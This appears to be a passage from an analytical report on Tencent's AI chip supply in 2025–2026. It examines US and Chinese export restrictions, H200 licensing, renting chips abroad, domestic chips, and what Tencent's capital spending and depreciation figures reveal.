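Caution may have played a small part in Tencent's underspending. In August, Robin Zhu, an analyst at Bernstein, asked why Tencent did not put much more money into its AI products. Lau answered that the company had to spend "smartly" and at the right pace, and should not simply spend as much as possible on chips, staff and marketing. However, most of his answer was about when to advertise the products, and Tencent had spent in line with its guidance in the first half. Its capex also rose in 2026, when it found more chips. Tencent did have a reason to blame supply in November, because investors were worried that it was spending too little. Caution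 could also help explain why it did not use the unspent money to buy more domestic chips, if it considered the available ones too weak or too difficult to use.

The licence requirement is a stronger explanation. If Tencent lost around 220,000 H20s, that alone would account for a shortfall of 18.5 billion yuan. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly requested a million H20s, and an equal split would have given Tencent more than 220,000.

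Tencent's capex was still high in the second quarter and fell only in the third, even though the licence requirement dates from April. Tencent may have kept receiving H20s that Nvidia had shipped before 9 April, because the server makers that buy many of Nvidia's chips need time to build and deliver the machines. Tencent attributed the growth of its operating capex in the second quarter to GPUs and servers.

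From August, the Chinese regulator's reported order probably mattered more than US licensing. Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth of H20s under its licences, and it should have sold far more if US licensing had been the only obstacle. The evidence for the order is weaker, because it comes from press reports that Tencent did not confirm on its calls. It is unclear whether any of the licences covered sales to Tencent. Nvidia also blamed growing competition in China for the missing purchase orders.

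The timing makes it difficult to tell how much of the shortfall each government caused. Tencent could have received many of its H20s in the spring, before the Chinese regulator acted, if the US had not required a licence, and it might have replaced some of the lost chips in the autumn without the Chinese order. Lau's explanation in November, a change in chip availability, is consistent with both the US requirement and the Chinese order.

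## Tencent's chip supply in 2026

Tencent spent less than planned in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips. In 2026, its possible substitutes for the H20 were Nvidia's more powerful H200, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and Chinese chips.

The table compares the H20 with the H200 and the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation that Chinese companies can only rent. The computing speeds again leave out sparsity. Total processing performance, the measure BIS uses in its rules, is the computing speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

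| | H20 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, 16-bit numbers | 148 teraflops | about 990 teraflops | about 2,250 teraflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 4.8 TB per second | 8.0 TB per second |
| Total processing performance | about 2,400 | about 15,800 | about 36,000 |

### The H200

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for applications to export the H200 to China with case-by-case review from 15 January. The change applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, and the H200 is well below both limits.

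The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions, which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from them.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the country.
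- An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States before each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must identify remote users in countries of concern, including China.

The last condition is awkward for a cloud company. Tencent could fairly easily account for chips that ran its own advertising system, but to rent chips out, it would have to disclose who its customers were. Its cloud business had the worst GPU shortage in the company.

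The easier review also applies only to chips going directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. Morgan Lewis notes that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would still face a presumption of denial. Tencent therefore had a better chance of getting H200s in Shenzhen than in Singapore.

A 25% tariff took effect on the same day. It applies to chips in the H200's performance range when they enter the United States, unless they are imported for an exempt use, such as in American data centers, research or startups, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the testing condition requires H200s bound for China to pass through the United States, where the tariff is due. On a chip with a customs value of $20,000, it would be $5,000. President Trump had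 announced in December that the US would receive 25% of H200 sales to China, and the government collects that share through the tariff.

The Chinese government was slower to approve H200 purchases. In mid-January, Mayer Brown cited reports that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies to buy them only if necessary. Later that month, four people told Reuters that the government had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. Officials were still deciding the conditions for these approvals. A fifth person said the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning approvals into orders, according to the Reuters story, which The Standard carried as *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*.

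By May, the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Nvidia had not delivered any. The Chinese government had told its technology companies to wait. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China was blocking the purchases to protect its chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Lutnick had an interest in blaming China, but the missing deliveries fit his account, since the US had already issued the licences.

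Even with both governments' approval, the US limit of 75,000 chips per company would have let three companies buy only 225,000, little more than half of what the Chinese government had reportedly approved for them. Filling all ten licences would have taken 750,000 chips, which the 50% condition would have allowed only if Nvidia had shipped 1.5 million H200s to American customers.

Adding 75,000 H200s would have greatly increased Tencent's training capacity. Together, they have the computing speed of about 500,000 H20s but the memory bandwidth of only about 90,000.

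There is no public evidence that Tencent received any of the chips. In its May forecast, Nvidia (2026) assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the quarter to July, and in August it assumed none for the following quarter. Forecasts do not rule out a small delivery, but these show that Nvidia was not counting on the licences.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents computing power uses chips in someone else's data centre. It sends its data and software over the internet and gets the results back. Tencent can train a model this way without owning the chips or bringing them into China.

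For a long time, a foreign company could legally buy Nvidia chips that Tencent was not allowed to buy and rent them to Tencent through the cloud. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

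Tencent reportedly did this through Datasection, a Japanese data-centre company, with contracts covering about 15,000 Blackwell chips. If they are B200s, their combined computing speed would equal that of nearly 230,000 H20s, about as many as Tencent's 2025 spending shortfall would have bought. Their combined memory bandwidth would equal that of only 30,000 H20s, so the contracts would have helped Tencent's training much more than its inference.

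On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. Exporters had asked because the Biden administration had moved this requirement, which dated from November 2023, into a broader rule that BIS stopped enforcing in 2025. Legitimate data-centre operators could keep using the chips they had until further notice. The guidance made it harder for Tencent to build its own data centres abroad with Nvidia chips, but did not stop it from renting from a company like Datasection.

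In November, BIS restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS reviews applications case by case. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies on that scale after receiving its chips, its owner or operator may need the licence instead of the exporter.

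The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. If the 15,000 Datasection chips were all B200s in one data centre, their combined performance would be about 45 times the threshold. Splitting them between several sites would not necessarily bring them under it, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one.

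BIS released the text on 16 November. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported for the Associated Press that it took effect immediately, but BIS's text gives the effective date as the day of publication in the Federal Register, 19 November. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company whose business depends on buying more Nvidia chips.

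The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies. Tencent could still rent chips abroad to choose which advertisements and videos to show users, its first priority for chips in 2025. The exemption is less useful for chips Tencent rented to train language models.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Japan is not on the list, so Datasection can still buy Nvidia chips for customers outside the restricted countries. Non-American companies will find it harder to build data centres in Southeast Asia, so Tencent will probably have fewer places to rent from.

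The rule came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. BIS gave a broader reason for the rule, which was to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the limits on shipping chips to China (BIS, 2026).

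### Domestic chips

Chinese-made chips need no American licence, and the Chinese government wants companies to use them. The main questions are how many Tencent can get and how well they run its models.

In May 2026, Tencent said that its cloud business had long lacked GPUs and that more domestic chips would arrive in the second half of the year. In August, it reported in its *Announcement of the Results* (2026) that it had "substantially stepped up" its purchases of computing power. Tencent needed the computing power because its new Hy3 model was popular with outside developers, its office and coding assistants were growing quickly, and it had begun a small test of an AI agent in WeChat.

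On the 18 November earnings call, James Mitchell said the domestic chips could already run inference efficiently for models such as Tencent's Hy4 flash and produced far more tokens than the company had expected a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) also reports that Tencent was still adding computing capacity from Chinese suppliers.

Mitchell attributed the improvement to inference efficiency, which software and model design can raise without any change to the chip. Martin Lau had a similar plan in May 2025, when he wanted Tencent to rely more on software and smaller models. But Mitchell was talking about highly efficient models, and a chip that runs those well may still be slow or expensive for a much larger one. Tencent did not publish token rates to compare with the H20's.

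The Berlin think tank MERICS wrote in 2026 that Chinese AI chips were neither plentiful nor powerful enough to meet local demand, especially from the large companies that develop their own models. It added that smaller companies with less urgent needs were easier to move to domestic chips. Tencent is one of the large companies and competes with ByteDance and Alibaba for the same supply.

The November rule could make this harder too. Some Chinese companies design advanced chips but rely on foreign factories to make them. BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the new rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to show this for chips designed by Chinese companies. Domestic supply will therefore depend more on factories in China.

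### What Tencent's spending shows

Tencent's capex rose in every quarter of 2026. The figures for the first half come from its August filing, and those for the third quarter from Yicai Global.

| 2026 | Capex (billion yuan) | Revenue (billion yuan) | Capex as share of revenue | Capex change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 31.9 | 196.5 | 16% | +16% |
| April to June | 52.8 | 204.8 | 26% | +176% |
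| July to September | 81.4 | 207.3 | 39% | +527% |
| Nine months | 166 | 608.5 | 27% | +179% |

Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was higher than in the whole of 2025. It was up 527% from a year earlier, partly because spending was very low then, when chips were scarce. It was three times the figure for the first quarter of 2025, the last quarter before the licence requirement.

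Tencent's chip supply may have grown less than its spending, partly because prices rose. Lau said equipment was expensive in 2026 and would stay so in 2027, before becoming much cheaper in 2028. Tencent did not say how much prices had risen. If they were 50% higher than in 2025, its nine-month capex, at 2.8 times the 2025 level, would have bought only about 1.9 times as much equipment. If Tencent also spent a larger share on domestic chips that do less work per yuan, its computing power would have grown even less.

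Prepayments also mean that Tencent spends money on chips before it receives them. Tencent paid 65.1 billion yuan for capex in the third quarter. Mitchell said that such payments had been unusually high in the second and third quarters, and that the prepayments would decline now that Tencent was securing long-term contracts. In 2025, Tencent usually paid for servers about two months after they arrived. If it instead prepays 10 billion yuan in September for servers that arrive in February, it spends the money the year before it gets the computing power.

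Tencent's net cash fell by 88.7 billion yuan between the end of March and the end of June, from 146.9 billion to 58.2 billion. The drop was far larger than the capex Tencent booked in the quarter. Prepayments may explain part of the difference, but dividends, share buybacks and investments also reduce net cash.

Capex also covers much besides chips, while Tencent's definition does not mention rented computing power, so the Datasection chips may hardly appear in it.

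Depreciation is a better guide to what has arrived, because a company normally starts to depreciate equipment when it is ready for use. Tencent's depreciation of property and equipment was 9.6 billion yuan in the second quarter, 57% more than a year earlier and 15% more than in the previous quarter. The figure includes buildings and also rises with equipment prices, but it suggests that Tencent's computing capacity was growing well before the third-quarter jump in capex. Depreciation grew much more slowly than spending, as it would if much of the equipment was new or had not yet arrived.

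Mitchell expected cash payments to stay near their peak through 2027. Lau said that the company could then use the finished infrastructure to train new models and generate tokens, and that its financial results would improve markedly in 2028.

### Slower training, enough inference

On the November call, two days after BIS released its rule, Lau also said that the new US limits reduced the advanced computing power available to all Chinese companies, whether they rented it abroad or built their own data centres there. He said training would suffer and Tencent's next-generation model might take longer to release. He thought domestic suppliers could fully support inference for Tencent's efficient models, and he expected all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run.

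This distinction makes technical sense. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work on the same job and constantly exchange results, so slow chips or slow links hold up the whole cluster. Inference is easier to divide because separate groups of servers can answer different users. A company with weaker chips can make up for them by installing more. The threshold in the November rule has a similar effect, because about 330 B200s can serve a lot of users but are a small cluster for training an advanced model.

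Lau had been more confident about training in May 2025, when he said that Tencent's high-end chips would last for several more generations of models. Tencent released Hy3 in July 2026, so his forecast was not obviously wrong. But losing access to rented chips should not have delayed the next model if Tencent's existing chips were enough to train it, so the company had probably come to depend on computing power abroad for at least part of its training.

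He did not say how long the delay might be, but he said computing efficiency was doubling every year in both training and inference. At that rate, a company that lost half its training capacity could, a year later, train the same model as quickly as before the loss. It would still be behind competitors that kept all their chips and made similar efficiency gains.
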